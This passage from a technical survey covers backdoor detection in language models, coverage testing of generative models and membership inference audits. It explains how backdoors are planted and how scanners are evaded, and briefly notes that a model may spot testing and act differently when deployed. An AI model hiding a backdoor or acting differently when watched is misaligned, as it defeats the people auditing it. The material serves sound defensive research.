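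The output is a ranking for a person to interpret. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few of the 518 groups of prompts because they were close to the triggers. They argue that any large set of prompts would contain such groups, but it might not cover a rarer topic.

### Comparing a model with its base

Many backdoored language models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. When the base is available, a tester can examine what the fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compared several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of a four-billion-parameter model.

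Petrowitsch and colleagues' best method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and finds the directions in which the difference is largest. It then translates each direction into a ranked list of words, using a matrix that estimates how a change at a given layer affects the final output. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the backdoor was among the first ten. They stress that this score is meant for comparing methods, not for detecting backdoors, because a real auditor doesn't know which word to look for.

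They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related trigger-scanning method ranked the trigger as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. Finding a phrase in the weights therefore shows only that the model learned to recognize it. The tester must still put the phrase in a prompt and check how the model responds.

An attacker can defeat comparisons of outputs and internal values by penalising the model during fine-tuning for favouring the backdoor's words on clean prompts, but the weight comparison is largely unaffected. Shuffling the hidden neurons defeats the weight comparison because the model's weights no longer line up with those of the base. The model still behaves identically, so the other comparisons work. No single method resisted both attacks, so a tester should run at least one comparison of each type.

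All these results concern triggers that are strings or fairly narrow topics. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", when the tester already knows the bad behaviour. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A tester who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still screen prompts while the model is in use. Obidov and Guo (2026) report in *LoRAScan* that such screening rejected 98.49% of malicious prompts for adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model.

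### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't solve the problem completely if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for two kinds of tester in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first considers a tester who has query access. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company builds in a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. If the last digits of an application contain a valid signature of the rest, the model reverses its decision. The company can then sell customers a small change to the requested amount that guarantees approval. The tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the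 backdoored model differs from the original. This kind of backdoor can be added to any model, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The method doesn't guarantee that the check stays hidden from someone who reads the weights.

The second tester has white-box access and the training data. The proof for this case covers certain training algorithms that draw random numbers, use them to compute fixed features of the input, and train only the part of the model that uses those features. The attacker draws the numbers from a distribution they have altered but otherwise follows the algorithm. For one such algorithm, random Fourier features, distinguishing the altered numbers from properly drawn ones would require efficiently solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. For networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs, the proof relies on the difficulty of finding a faint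 pattern hidden in random data.

"Efficient" here means in polynomial time, as "quickly" does in the definition of NP. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an exhaustive search, but nobody could finish one on a large model. The white-box result also doesn't extend to deep networks trained in the usual way, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training algorithms.

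Users still have some defenses. They can supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the trainer used them, or add noise to every input in the hope of breaking the trigger. The noise works only if the user knows roughly how large the trigger's changes are. A little extra training is less promising, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

Attackers who can only poison data have less freedom. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. For the attack to work, the training procedure must learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot hide the trigger by choosing a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

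In October 2026, this result was reassuring about what poisoning can hide, but it gives little direct help with scanning. It assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which the tester lacks. It also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists.

### Certified detection

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a backdoor detector with a proof that it will catch every attack that meets a stated condition.

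The detector takes one image from each class, makes many copies of each with random noise added, and records the share of copies that the model assigns to each class. It averages each class's share over the images and keeps the largest average. In a clean model with four classes, each noisy image mostly keeps its own label, so every class averages about 0.25. In a backdoored model with class 4 as the target, noise might push images of the other three classes into class 4 about 40% of the time. If the image of class 4 always keeps its label, the average for class 4 is (3 × 0.4 + 1) / 4, or 0.55.

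To decide how high is too high, the tester trains a few clean reference models on a small clean dataset and computes the same number for each. If s is the resulting threshold, the detector is certain to raise an alarm when

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any image, measured as a straight-line distance, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. π is the lowest share of noisy copies of a triggered image that still get the attacker's answer. Φ⁻¹ is defined as in randomized smoothing, which inspired the proof. With σ = 0.5, s = 0.4 and π = 0.95, the limit on Δ is 0.5 × (0.25 + 1.64), or about 0.95. The 4-by-4 white square on a black background changes the image by a distance of 4, so this guarantee wouldn't cover it.

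Xiang and colleagues tested attacks with triggers no longer than 0.75 and a success rate above 90%.

| Images | Detected | Guaranteed by the proof | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

The guarantee does not cover attacks with several triggers or several targets, and it was weakest on TinyImageNet, the dataset with the most classes. It is compatible with the impossibility result because the two concern different triggers. The guarantee's proof requires a trigger that still works despite surrounding noise. A backdoor triggered by a digital signature hidden in an input's last digits does not meet this condition, because the signature stops working when noise changes those digits.

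## Generative models as the tool and as the thing tested

Generative models, which produce text, images or other data, have two roles in testing. A tester can train one on ordinary inputs and use it to measure how varied the tests for another model are, or to discard tests that look nothing like real data. The generative model can also be the thing tested, as with a chatbot or an image generator. Papers often discuss both roles under one name, although a model used as a tool has to describe the inputs well, while the hard part of testing one is deciding whether its output is acceptable.

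### Describing an image with a few numbers

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but most settings of those pixels look like static. The visible features of a digit, such as its stroke thickness or slant, take far fewer numbers to describe. A variational autoencoder is a generative model that learns such a description from unlabeled examples. Its encoder network turns an image into a mean and a spread for each of a small number of coordinates, and its decoder network turns a point sampled from that distribution back into an image.

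Training maximises

average of log p(x | z) − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, 1))

where x is the image and z its coordinates. The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the image well. KL measures how far the encoder's distribution for each coordinate, q, is from a standard bell curve. This penalty keeps the coordinates of all the images packed around zero, so a tester knows roughly how common each value should be. β sets the weight of the penalty and is 1 in the basic version.

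Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (*Input Distribution Coverage*, 2023) illustrate this with dSprites, a set of images of white squares, ellipses and hearts on a black background. Their autoencoder reduced each image's 4,096 pixels to coordinates that visibly matched horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. Coordinates are seldom this easy to interpret. Some carry almost no information because the encoder gives nearly every image the same value, so Dola and colleagues drop any coordinate whose average KL divergence is below 0.01.

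### Counting combinations

To turn coordinates into coverage, a tester needs a finite list of conditions. The usual way is to divide each coordinate into intervals that should each contain an equal share of ordinary inputs. With four intervals on a standard bell curve, the cuts are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. Suppose an autoencoder has three coordinates and the test suite has four images:

| Image | Coordinates | Intervals |
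|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2, 0.3, 0.9 | 1, 3, 4 |
| B | −0.2, 0.5, 0.1 | 2, 3, 3 |
| C | −0.9, 0.4, 1.5 | 1, 3, 4 |
| D | 1.1, −0.8, 0.2 | 4, 1, 3 |

Manifold combination coverage, first defined in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020), counts complete combinations of intervals, or cells:

MCC(T) = (cells that contain at least one test in T) / k^d

With k = 4 intervals and d = 3 coordinates, there are 64 cells. Images A and C share a cell, so the suite covers 3 of the 64.

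Input distribution coverage, a measure by Dola and colleagues, counts combinations of only t coordinates at a time. The number of possible combinations is the number of ways to choose t coordinates, multiplied by k^t.

| What the tester counts | Possible | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single intervals (t = 1) | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| Pairs (t = 2) | 48 | 9 | 19% |
| Triples (t = 3), the same as full cells here | 64 | 3 | 5% |

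Each image covers three pairs, so 16 well-chosen images can cover all 48. Covering all 64 cells takes at least 64 images.

This difference grows quickly with the number of coordinates. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl used seven coordinates with five or six intervals each, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells. A suite of 10,000 tests can therefore cover at most 13% or 4% of them. For some of the datasets that Dola and colleagues studied, the full count would be around 10^81, so they count triples. They also leave out combinations that only extremely improbable inputs could produce.

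Both measures depend only on the test suite and the autoencoder, not on the model under test or its outputs, so a tester can compute a score once and reuse it for every model that takes the same inputs. Neuron coverage changes with the model. Byun and colleagues give the example of two networks with different activation functions. Sigmoid units always output a positive number, so one input brings neuron coverage close to 100% at a threshold of 0, but the same input scores much lower with tanh units because they can output negative numbers.

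Gaps in this kind of coverage are also easier to interpret, because the decoder can generate an example from an empty cell. In one demonstration, Byun and colleagues divided two coordinates into ten intervals each, giving 100 cells, and used a suite of 45 digit images that deliberately contained no 2s or 6s. The images covered 34 of the cells. Decoding some of the empty cells produced the missing digits, and decoding another produced a 0 in a style that the suite lacked.

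### Rejecting unrealistic tests

An autoencoder assigns coordinates to any image, including pure noise. The coordinates are meaningful only for inputs like those in the autoencoder's training data, as *TEASMA* (2023) notes, so a tester needs to filter out other inputs.

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) count an image as invalid if the autoencoder has a low probability of reproducing it. To set the cut-off, they mix ordinary inputs with images from an unrelated dataset and choose the probability that best separates the two groups.

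They applied this check to three tools that generate tests for neural networks, including DeepXplore, which introduced neuron coverage. On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid, and in the worst case all of them were. Invalid tests can also inflate coverage. On a small digit network, the first 100 valid inputs from DeepXplore covered 69.2% of the neurons, and adding the first 100 invalid ones raised coverage to 80.8%.

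The check can take far longer than computing the coverage measure. In their 2023 experiments, Dola and colleagues trained the encoder a little further on each test image and measured how much the fit improved. The fit improves little for an ordinary image because the encoder already suits it. For 10,000 images, this took 2.3 to 3 hours, while all the other steps together took about a minute at most. On CIFAR-10, a faster filter cut the total from 11,047 seconds to 893, but it relies on a classifier's scores, so it needs labelled data.

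A realism filter is risky in a security test because an attacker can send any input the system accepts, realistic or not. For example, a good filter might well reject a digit with the white-square trigger. Security testers should test the rejected inputs separately.

### Whether the combinations track variety and failures

The dSprites images are useful for checking whether the measure responds to variety, because their makers generated each image from known settings. In one comparison, Dola and colleagues started with images in two of the six size ranges, which covered 60.6% of the triples. Adding about 12,000 images in a third size range raised coverage to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 in the two original ranges raised it only to 63.2%. Across 750 comparisons of this kind, the smaller but more varied addition raised coverage more in 585 cases. The researchers found no such advantage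 for rotation. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so many of the new rotations produced no new images.

The evidence on failures is weaker. Dola and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images. But they built each suite by adding images to the previous one, so both numbers could only rise or stay level. Adding images at random would probably produce a high correlation too.

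Byun and colleagues fixed the testing budget at 10,000 images and tested nine small networks, three each for digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and steering a car from camera images. Selecting tests by manifold coverage worked well for steering, where the tests came from different conditions than the training data. With six intervals per coordinate, 40% to 65% of the selected tests exposed a failure, compared with 16% to 17% for random selection. Manifold coverage did about as well as random selection on CIFAR-10 and worse on digits, at 7% to 8% against about 11%.

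Byun and colleagues found that a simpler rule, choosing the inputs on which the model was most uncertain, beat manifold coverage on all three tasks. The rule exposed failures in 25% to 43% of the selected images for the two classification tasks and 56% to 78% for steering. Combining it with any coverage criterion lowered these rates. Manifold coverage was more useful for keeping a test suite balanced. On the steering data, it raised a score for how closely the suite's mix of answers matched the training data's from 0.64 for random selection to between 0.76 and 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match.

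These experiments concern ordinary mistakes. Byun and colleagues deliberately exclude adversarial inputs. They compare testing for ordinary mistakes to functional testing of software, and testing with adversarial inputs to penetration testing.

A later tool from Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) reverses the procedure by choosing combinations of coordinates, including rare ones, and generating new test inputs from them. Its developers report that it targets rare failures more effectively than earlier methods.

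### How the score depends on the autoencoder

A latent-space score (one based on an autoencoder's coordinates) depends heavily on the autoencoder's architecture, though not on the tested model's. Dola and colleagues trained four autoencoders on CIFAR-10 and found 11, 11, 25 and 63 informative coordinates. With 20 intervals per coordinate, 11 coordinates give 1.3 million possible triples of intervals and 63 give 318 million. The same test suite therefore gets a different coverage percentage from each autoencoder. Dola and colleagues also chose 20 intervals partly so that no standard test set would exceed 80%, which left room for improvement in later experiments. Readers therefore need to know both the autoencoder and the number of intervals to interpret a coverage percentage.

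The real distribution of coordinates never matches the bell curve perfectly. Byun and colleagues therefore place their cuts so that each interval holds an equal share of the training data. Dola and colleagues use the bell curve itself, and the autoencoders that matched it best gave the highest coverage.

Coverage can't include a feature that the autoencoder doesn't capture. For ImageNet, Dola and colleagues trained the autoencoder on photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, but tested the classifiers on 224 by 224 versions. The coverage measure therefore can't detect differences that are lost in the shrinking.

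The generative model also has to be trained, and it can be much larger than the model being tested. The autoencoders of Byun and colleagues had 13 to 38 million parameters, while the largest network they tested had fewer than one million. The effort is easier to justify for a team that tests many models on one kind of input.

### Output with no single right answer

A generative model's output is usually harder to judge than a classifier's label, which is either right or wrong. A chatbot can phrase a correct answer in thousands of ways, and a request for a poem has no correct answer. Aleti (2023) points out in *Software Testing of Generative AI Systems* that human evaluators may also disagree about the same output.

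A few questions still have a simple oracle. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their backdoor scanner on models that repeated a fixed sentence after the trigger, so a program only had to look for that sentence. A string search won't find a backdoor that makes a model subtly biased.

Reference answers work for factual questions, but people have to write them, and if a model saw a public set of questions and answers during training, its score partly measures memory. Metamorphic testing avoids reference answers by checking a relation between outputs, for example that a question and its paraphrase get answers with the same meaning. This can expose an inconsistent model but not one that is consistently wrong, and Aleti notes that a suitable relation may not exist for every test. Comparing two models has a similar weakness, since both may make the same mistake.

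Aleti suggests learning an oracle from human evaluators, because people can't label every output of a large test suite. In practice, testers often have another model judge the output.

### An image generator has no fixed training inputs

A generator's input can be as difficult to handle in testing as its output. BigGAN, an image generator, takes a class label and a list of random numbers and produces a picture of that class. It has no fixed set of training inputs, because training draws new random numbers from a bell curve each time and uses the photographs only as examples of what the output should look like.

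Several coverage criteria depend on a set of training inputs. Strong activation coverage, for instance, counts neurons that exceed their highest output on those inputs. For BigGAN, that maximum tends to rise with the number of random inputs the tester draws. Yuan and colleagues used a large random sample in place of training inputs and got erratic results. On a generator trained on ImageNet, strong activation coverage was 0.03% for a suite with every class but 0.64% for a suite with half the classes.

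Their own covariance-based criterion, NLC, can work without training inputs. To test it on BigGAN, they made a suite of 32,000 inputs spread evenly over the classes, and four smaller suites. They expected a missing class to reduce variety more than having fewer inputs per class. The table lists the suites for the generator trained on CIFAR-10 in the expected order.

| Test suite | Inputs | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | NLC |
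|---|---|---|---|
| Every class | 32,000 | 86.66% | 1,051.6 |
| Every class, half the inputs | 16,000 | 84.88% | 776.3 |
| Every class, a tenth of the inputs | 3,200 | 79.70% | 653.6 |
| Half the classes | 16,000 | 82.85% | 280.7 |
| A tenth of the classes | 3,200 | 76.90% | 178.9 |

Neuron coverage ranks 16,000 inputs from half the classes above 3,200 inputs from all of them, so it mostly reflects the size of the test suite. NLC is the only criterion in the comparison that gives the expected order both here and on the ImageNet generator.

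This is good evidence that NLC can detect a missing class in a generator. But the class label is part of the input, so a tester could count the labels instead. Yuan and colleagues did not judge any of the generated images, so the experiment doesn't show whether higher NLC goes with finding more bad images. Their tests with adversarial inputs used only classifiers. Kim and colleagues' objections, such as the dependence on test order, also apply to generators.

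### Criteria for language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and its internal values change at each step. As in recurrent networks, a neuron's behaviour over time therefore matters as well as its highest value. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes nine criteria for this setting.

Four of LeCov's coverage criteria concern attention heads, the parts of a transformer that draw information from other positions in the text. A head outputs a long list of numbers at each step, which LeCov reduces to its mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided it is) or kurtosis (how much weight the extreme values have). It then divides the range of that statistic into k sections and counts how many the test suite reaches, much as k-multisection coverage does for a single neuron.

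Three criteria count neurons. Instant hyperactive coverage is the share of neurons that exceed a threshold h at any step. Instant top-k coverage is the share that rank among the k most active in their layer at any step. The frequent version requires more than r active steps within one answer:

FHNC = (neurons that exceed h at more than r steps for at least one test) / (all neurons)

Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9 while the model generates five tokens. With h = 0.5, it is active at three steps. The instant criterion counts it, and the frequent criterion counts it if r is 2 but not if r is 3. Reordering the five values would not change either result, so LeCov tracks activations over time without recording their order. DeepStellar's transitions and TESTRNN's temporal coverage both record order, though coarsely.

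The last two criteria divide the model's uncertainty into sections. One uses the average likelihood of the output and the other uses entropy, H = −Σ p · log p, summed over the probabilities p of the possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. A tester can compute both measures from token probabilities, without access to the weights, while the other seven criteria need the model's internal values.

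Xie and colleagues tried the criteria on three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, all from 2023 and far behind current ones. They first checked whether coverage reflects the variety of the questions. On LLaMA2-7B, top-k coverage was 18.8% for 1,000 tests generated from questions in one category and 32.1% for tests generated from all the categories. Instant hyperactive coverage was already 90.8% with one category, so it had little room to rise, and it reached 99.6% with all of them.

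They then used coverage to guide a search for prompts that produce false or toxic answers. The search altered prompts by replacing, deleting, inserting or swapping words, or by adding punctuation. It kept the prompts that raised coverage and altered them further. On average across four datasets, 76% of the tests on LLaMA2-7B triggered a failure, compared with 57% for the baseline methods. On Vicuna, the figures were 49% and 43%.

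One baseline kept altered prompts at random, so comparing against it isolates the effect of coverage. On one set of factual questions, this baseline reached 60% on LLaMA2-7B, while instant hyperactive coverage reached 86%. Instant hyperactive coverage gave the best results in most settings, which is odd because after 1,000 tests it is so close to its maximum that it can rarely reward a new prompt. The criteria were also inconsistent at ranking existing tests by how likely they were to fail. On LLaMA2-7B, likelihood coverage ranked tests better than chance on one set of questions and worse than chance on another.

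Xie and colleagues did not compare failing prompts with equally altered but harmless ones. Ren and colleagues used this control in their transformer experiments and found the weakness of the older neuron criteria.

### Language models as judges

The oracles in the LeCov experiments were themselves language models. GPT-judge classified answers as truthful or not, and LlamaGuard classified continuations as toxic or not, so every reported failure is a failure according to one of these models.

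A fairly accurate judge can still distort the count. If 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are false, a judge that catches 90% of the false answers and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones reports 90 + 90 = 180 failures, half of them mistakes. Judge errors can also distort comparisons between search methods. If one method produces stranger prompts, the judge may make more mistakes on the answers, which could partly explain a gap as small as the one on Vicuna.

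Altered prompts make judging even harder. Deleting a word can change a question's meaning or make it nonsense, so an answer right for the original may be wrong for the new version. A tester should have people check a sample of the answers from each method, including some the judge passed, and report the judge's true and false positive rates along with the failure counts.

Even a perfect judge can assess only how the model behaves during a test, and a model that detects signs of testing may behave differently once deployed.

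### Recurrent, latent-space and language-model criteria compared

| | Recurrent criteria (DeepStellar, TESTRNN) | Latent-space criteria (manifold and input distribution coverage) | Language-model criteria (LeCov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the tested model | White-box | None for the score; queries to run the tests | White-box for seven criteria; token probabilities for two |
| Calibration data | Training data, to set ranges or map states | Training data or similar, for the autoencoder; unrelated data, for the realism filter | Ranges for the sections; thresholds for the neurons |
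| Oracle in the experiments | The seed input's label, for small changes | Known labels | Another language model |
| Main cost | Recording internal values at each step, again for each new model | Training the autoencoder once; filtering each test | Recording values for each token; judging each answer |
| Evidence on adversarial inputs | Guided searches found more than random ones, by widely varying margins | Indirect: coverage responds to tests from generators, one of them adversarial | Guided searches found more false and toxic answers, with no strict limit on the changes |
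| Evidence on backdoors | Small rises on one poisoned digit network, with a known trigger | These papers report none | Xie and colleagues report none |

There is no evidence that latent-space criteria detect backdoors, and their score does not depend on the model under test, so a clean network and a poisoned one always get the same score on the same suite. These criteria therefore can't reproduce the contrast that Huang and colleagues found with TESTRNN, where triggered images raised coverage only in the poisoned network. At best, the coordinates could show that a suite contains something unusual. A tester who has the poisoned training data might train an autoencoder that learns the trigger as a feature, but searching that data for suspicious records would be more direct.

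Latent-space coverage is also a poor fit for adversarial inputs. Changing each pixel by a few brightness levels will often leave an image in the same cell, although the encoder is a neural network and a hostile change might move the image further. One passing test then marks the cell as covered, even though it still contains a vast number of untested variants of the same image. Latent-space coverage is better suited to describing the range of ordinary inputs in a test suite and finding what is missing.

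For language models, the gap in the evidence is easier to close, because the LeCov criteria respond to the model's internal values. A tester could measure coverage on a clean and a backdoored model, with and without the trigger, as Huang and colleagues did. The criteria would probably miss a backdoor whose only internal sign is the order of the activations. TESTRNN's temporal coverage could be added for this case, since it needs only one number per step, for which the entropy of the next token would be a natural choice. None of these papers tests the combination.

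Moving criteria between kinds of model is still an open problem in general. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 studies in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* and listed generalising across tasks and models among the field's unsolved challenges. Evidence about a generator's privacy has to come from membership tests on its training records, not from any of the three families.

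## Auditing a model for membership inference

A membership audit compares a model's behaviour on records from its training set (members) with its behaviour on similar records from outside it (non-members). If the two groups differ in some other way, such as date or subject, the audit measures that difference too. The safest plan is to draw both groups at random from one pool before training:

1. Split the pool at random, and train the model on one half only.
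2. Choose an attack that suits the available access and computing budget.
3. Train reference models on random subsets of similar data, if the attack needs them.
4. Give every record a score, with higher scores for likelier members.
5. Set a threshold, and report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

A developer can follow all five steps, but an outsider who receives a finished model can't make the random split. Many flawed audits of language models used a poor substitute for that split.

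### What average accuracy hides

In their 2021 paper on membership inference, Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both are 50.05% accurate on average, but attack B is practically useless, while attack A exposes ten people in every 10,000 with certainty.

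The loss rule, which guesses "member" whenever a record's loss is below a threshold, has a similar problem. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy, it was right about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the rule ranks as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. The rule was more reliable for non-members, as the 1% of images with the highest losses were all non-members, but learning that a person was absent from a dataset is rarely a serious breach of privacy.

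By contrast, an attack by Long and colleagues had an average accuracy of only 53.5% on CIFAR-10 but found 2.2% of members at the same low false positive rate. An auditor who reports only average accuracy can therefore miss a few badly exposed people.

### The likelihood ratio attack

The loss rule applies one threshold to all records, although some are easy to classify whether or not the model trained on them. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in the same paper, instead compares the model's score on each record with the scores from reference models, some trained with that record and some without it.

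The score comes from p, the probability that the model gives the right label:

φ = log( p / (1 − p) )

This conversion makes the scores roughly follow a normal (bell) curve, which *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes as a common step before an attack. LiRA fits one normal curve to the scores of the models trained with the record and another to the scores of those trained without it. The result is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the score φ of the model under test:

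Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

Suppose that models trained with a certain image have an average score of 4.0 on it, and models trained without it have an average of 2.5. Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.7. The model under test gives the right label a probability of 0.985, which is a score of 4.2. That is 0.29 standard deviations above the mean with the record and 2.43 above the mean without it, so

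Λ = exp(−0.29² / 2) / exp(−2.43² / 2) = 0.96 / 0.052 ≈ 18

A score of 4.2 is about 18 times as likely if the model trained on the image as if it didn't, so it multiplies the odds of membership by about 18. If only one candidate in 100 is a member, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%.

A ratio of 18 also does not meet a strict false positive limit, because about 0.75% of models trained without the image would score above 4.2. To hold that share to 0.1% for this image, the tester would need a threshold of about 4.66, which only 17% of models trained on the image would exceed.

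The tester can use the same reference models for every record. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 models, each on a random half of the data, with every record in exactly half of the training sets. Each CIFAR model took about six minutes to train, or roughly a day for all 256 on one machine. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.0% for the loss rule on both.

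Those results are from 2021, but LiRA is still the usual attack to compare others against. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports that newer attacks do better when compute is limited, but don't beat LiRA when the tester can train more than 128 reference models.

### Cheaper attacks

| Attack | What it needs besides queries | How it scores a record |
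|---|---|---|
| Loss rule | Nothing | The model's loss on the record |
| Augmentation attack | One reference model; labels are enough | Whether the label survives small shifts of the image |
| Difficulty calibration | One reference model | The model's loss minus the reference model's loss |
| Quantile regression | Known non-members | How the score compares with a prediction for a similar non-member |
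| RMIA | A few reference models and some comparison records | The share of comparison records that it beats |
| Offline LiRA | Many models trained without the record | How unusual the score is for a non-member |
| Online LiRA | Many models trained with and without the record | The ratio of the two normal curves |

RMIA, the attack in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, makes better use of a few reference models by comparing each record with other records. It divides the model's probability for a record by the typical probability across the reference models, and does the same for many comparison records. A record scores highly if its ratio is larger than most of theirs.

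Offline LiRA fits only the curve for models trained without the record, so a tester can train the reference models once and then test any new record. In the example above, the tester would judge the record by the 0.75% chance that a model trained without it would score over 4.2. Carlini and colleagues found that this shortcut lowered the true positive rate by at most 20%. Jebreel and Sánchez found a much larger drop on CIFAR-10, where the share of members identified fell from 10.3% to between 3.3% and 4.5%, so the offline version may not be nearly as good.

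### Better-trained models and rarer members

LiRA works best on models that are overconfident about their training data. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the attack on models with stronger safeguards against overfitting, such as dropout (switching off random neurons during training) and more varied alterations of the training images. They also attacked models that were pretrained on ImageNet and that they only fine-tuned. The table gives the share of members that the best version of LiRA found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

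| Training | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 members found | CIFAR-100 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LiRA recipe | 93.6% | 10.3% | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| Stronger safeguards | 94.1% | 3.5% | 68.2% | 3.1% |
| Safeguards and fine-tuning | 97.0% | 0.8% | 83.6% | 2.4% |

Leakage fell sharply with almost no loss of accuracy. But the last row covers only the fine-tuning images, and the model could still leak its ImageNet training data. These safeguards also differ from adversarial training, which can itself affect leakage.

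Jebreel and Sánchez suggest using the ratio of average test loss to average training loss as a quick warning sign that doesn't require running an attack. The ratio was 71 for the original CIFAR-10 model, even though training and test accuracy differed by only six points, and the safeguards cut it to 1.9. It is useful for comparing training recipes, but because it relies on averages, a low ratio doesn't rule out a few exposed records.

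For the figures in the table, the tester set the threshold knowing which examples were members. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to know the worst case. A real attacker has to set the threshold using reference models, and it may not transfer to the target model. On the CIFAR-10 models with stronger safeguards, thresholds meant to give a false positive rate of 0.001% gave 0.033% on average.

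False positives matter more when members are rare. If a share π of the candidates are members, the share of flagged records that really are members is

precision = π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

An attack with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1% is correct in 98% of its flags if half of the candidates are members, but in only 34% if one in 100 is a member. An audit should therefore state how common members are in the situation it is meant to represent.

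### The full-pipeline comparison

Which attack does best depends on the measure. In May 2026, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, compared attacks across datasets, architectures and training methods, with only five reference models. They set thresholds in two ways. In "audit mode" the tester uses the true membership labels, and in "attack mode" only the reference models. These are their results for a standard network on CIFAR-100:

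| Attack | Average accuracy, audit mode | Average accuracy, attack mode | Members found at 0.1% false positives, audit mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 74.2% | 67.5% | 2.5% |
| RMIA | 75.3% | 74.3% | 9.4% |
| Modified entropy | 82.0% | 80.3% | 8.9% |
| Quantile regression | 80.5% | 80.5% | 0.2% |

Quantile regression has one of the best averages but identifies almost no members at the low false positive rate. RMIA has a middling average but the best result at that rate. LiRA does poorly because it has so little information. The reference models were trained on separate data, so they presumably gave LiRA only the curve for non-members, fitted to five points.

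The result for modified entropy may be inflated. This attack combines the probabilities of the right and wrong labels into one score and sets a separate threshold for each class. In audit mode, Chen and colleagues tuned those 100 thresholds on the same records they then scored, which can overstate an attack's success. Carlini and colleagues had measured only 1.4% for a similar attack on CIFAR-100, though on a different network. On a set of ImageNet photographs, the average accuracy of modified entropy fell from 63.0% in audit mode to 56.1% in attack mode.

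The CIFAR-100 network was also badly overfitted, with an accuracy of almost 100% on its training images and 62% on new ones. Across the study, attacks generally did better as this gap grew. Giving 10% of the training images wrong labels raised the accuracy of the modified entropy attack to 87.5%, because the network had to memorise those images individually. Fine-tuning a pretrained network lowered the attack's accuracy from 82.3% to 58.2%, but lowered that of quantile regression only from 81.1% to 72.6%.

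Chen and colleagues recommend RMIA for confidently identifying exposed individuals, and quantile regression when the tester doesn't know the true members. They also score attacks for use by a copyright owner who wants to miss almost none of the works in a training set and can tolerate false alarms. For this use, they measure the share of non-members an attack can rule out while still identifying 99.9% of members. On CIFAR-100, modified entropy ruled out 60.7% and RMIA 47.9%.

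### Attacks that flag different records

Two attacks with similar scores can expose different people. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven attacks on five datasets, repeating each with different random seeds. At a false positive rate of 10%, two runs of the same attack typically had less than 40% of their correctly flagged members in common. The loss rule, which involves no randomness, was the exception. Agreement was lowest among the most confident predictions. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, most attacks had fewer than ten members that every run found.

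Different attacks also identified different records as members. One of the seven, the reference attack, scores a record by how many reference models give it a lower probability than the model under test does. On CIFAR-10, the reference attack and LiRA used the same 20 reference models and had similar average performance, with AUCs of 0.61 and 0.59. Together they still found about twice as many members as either did alone.

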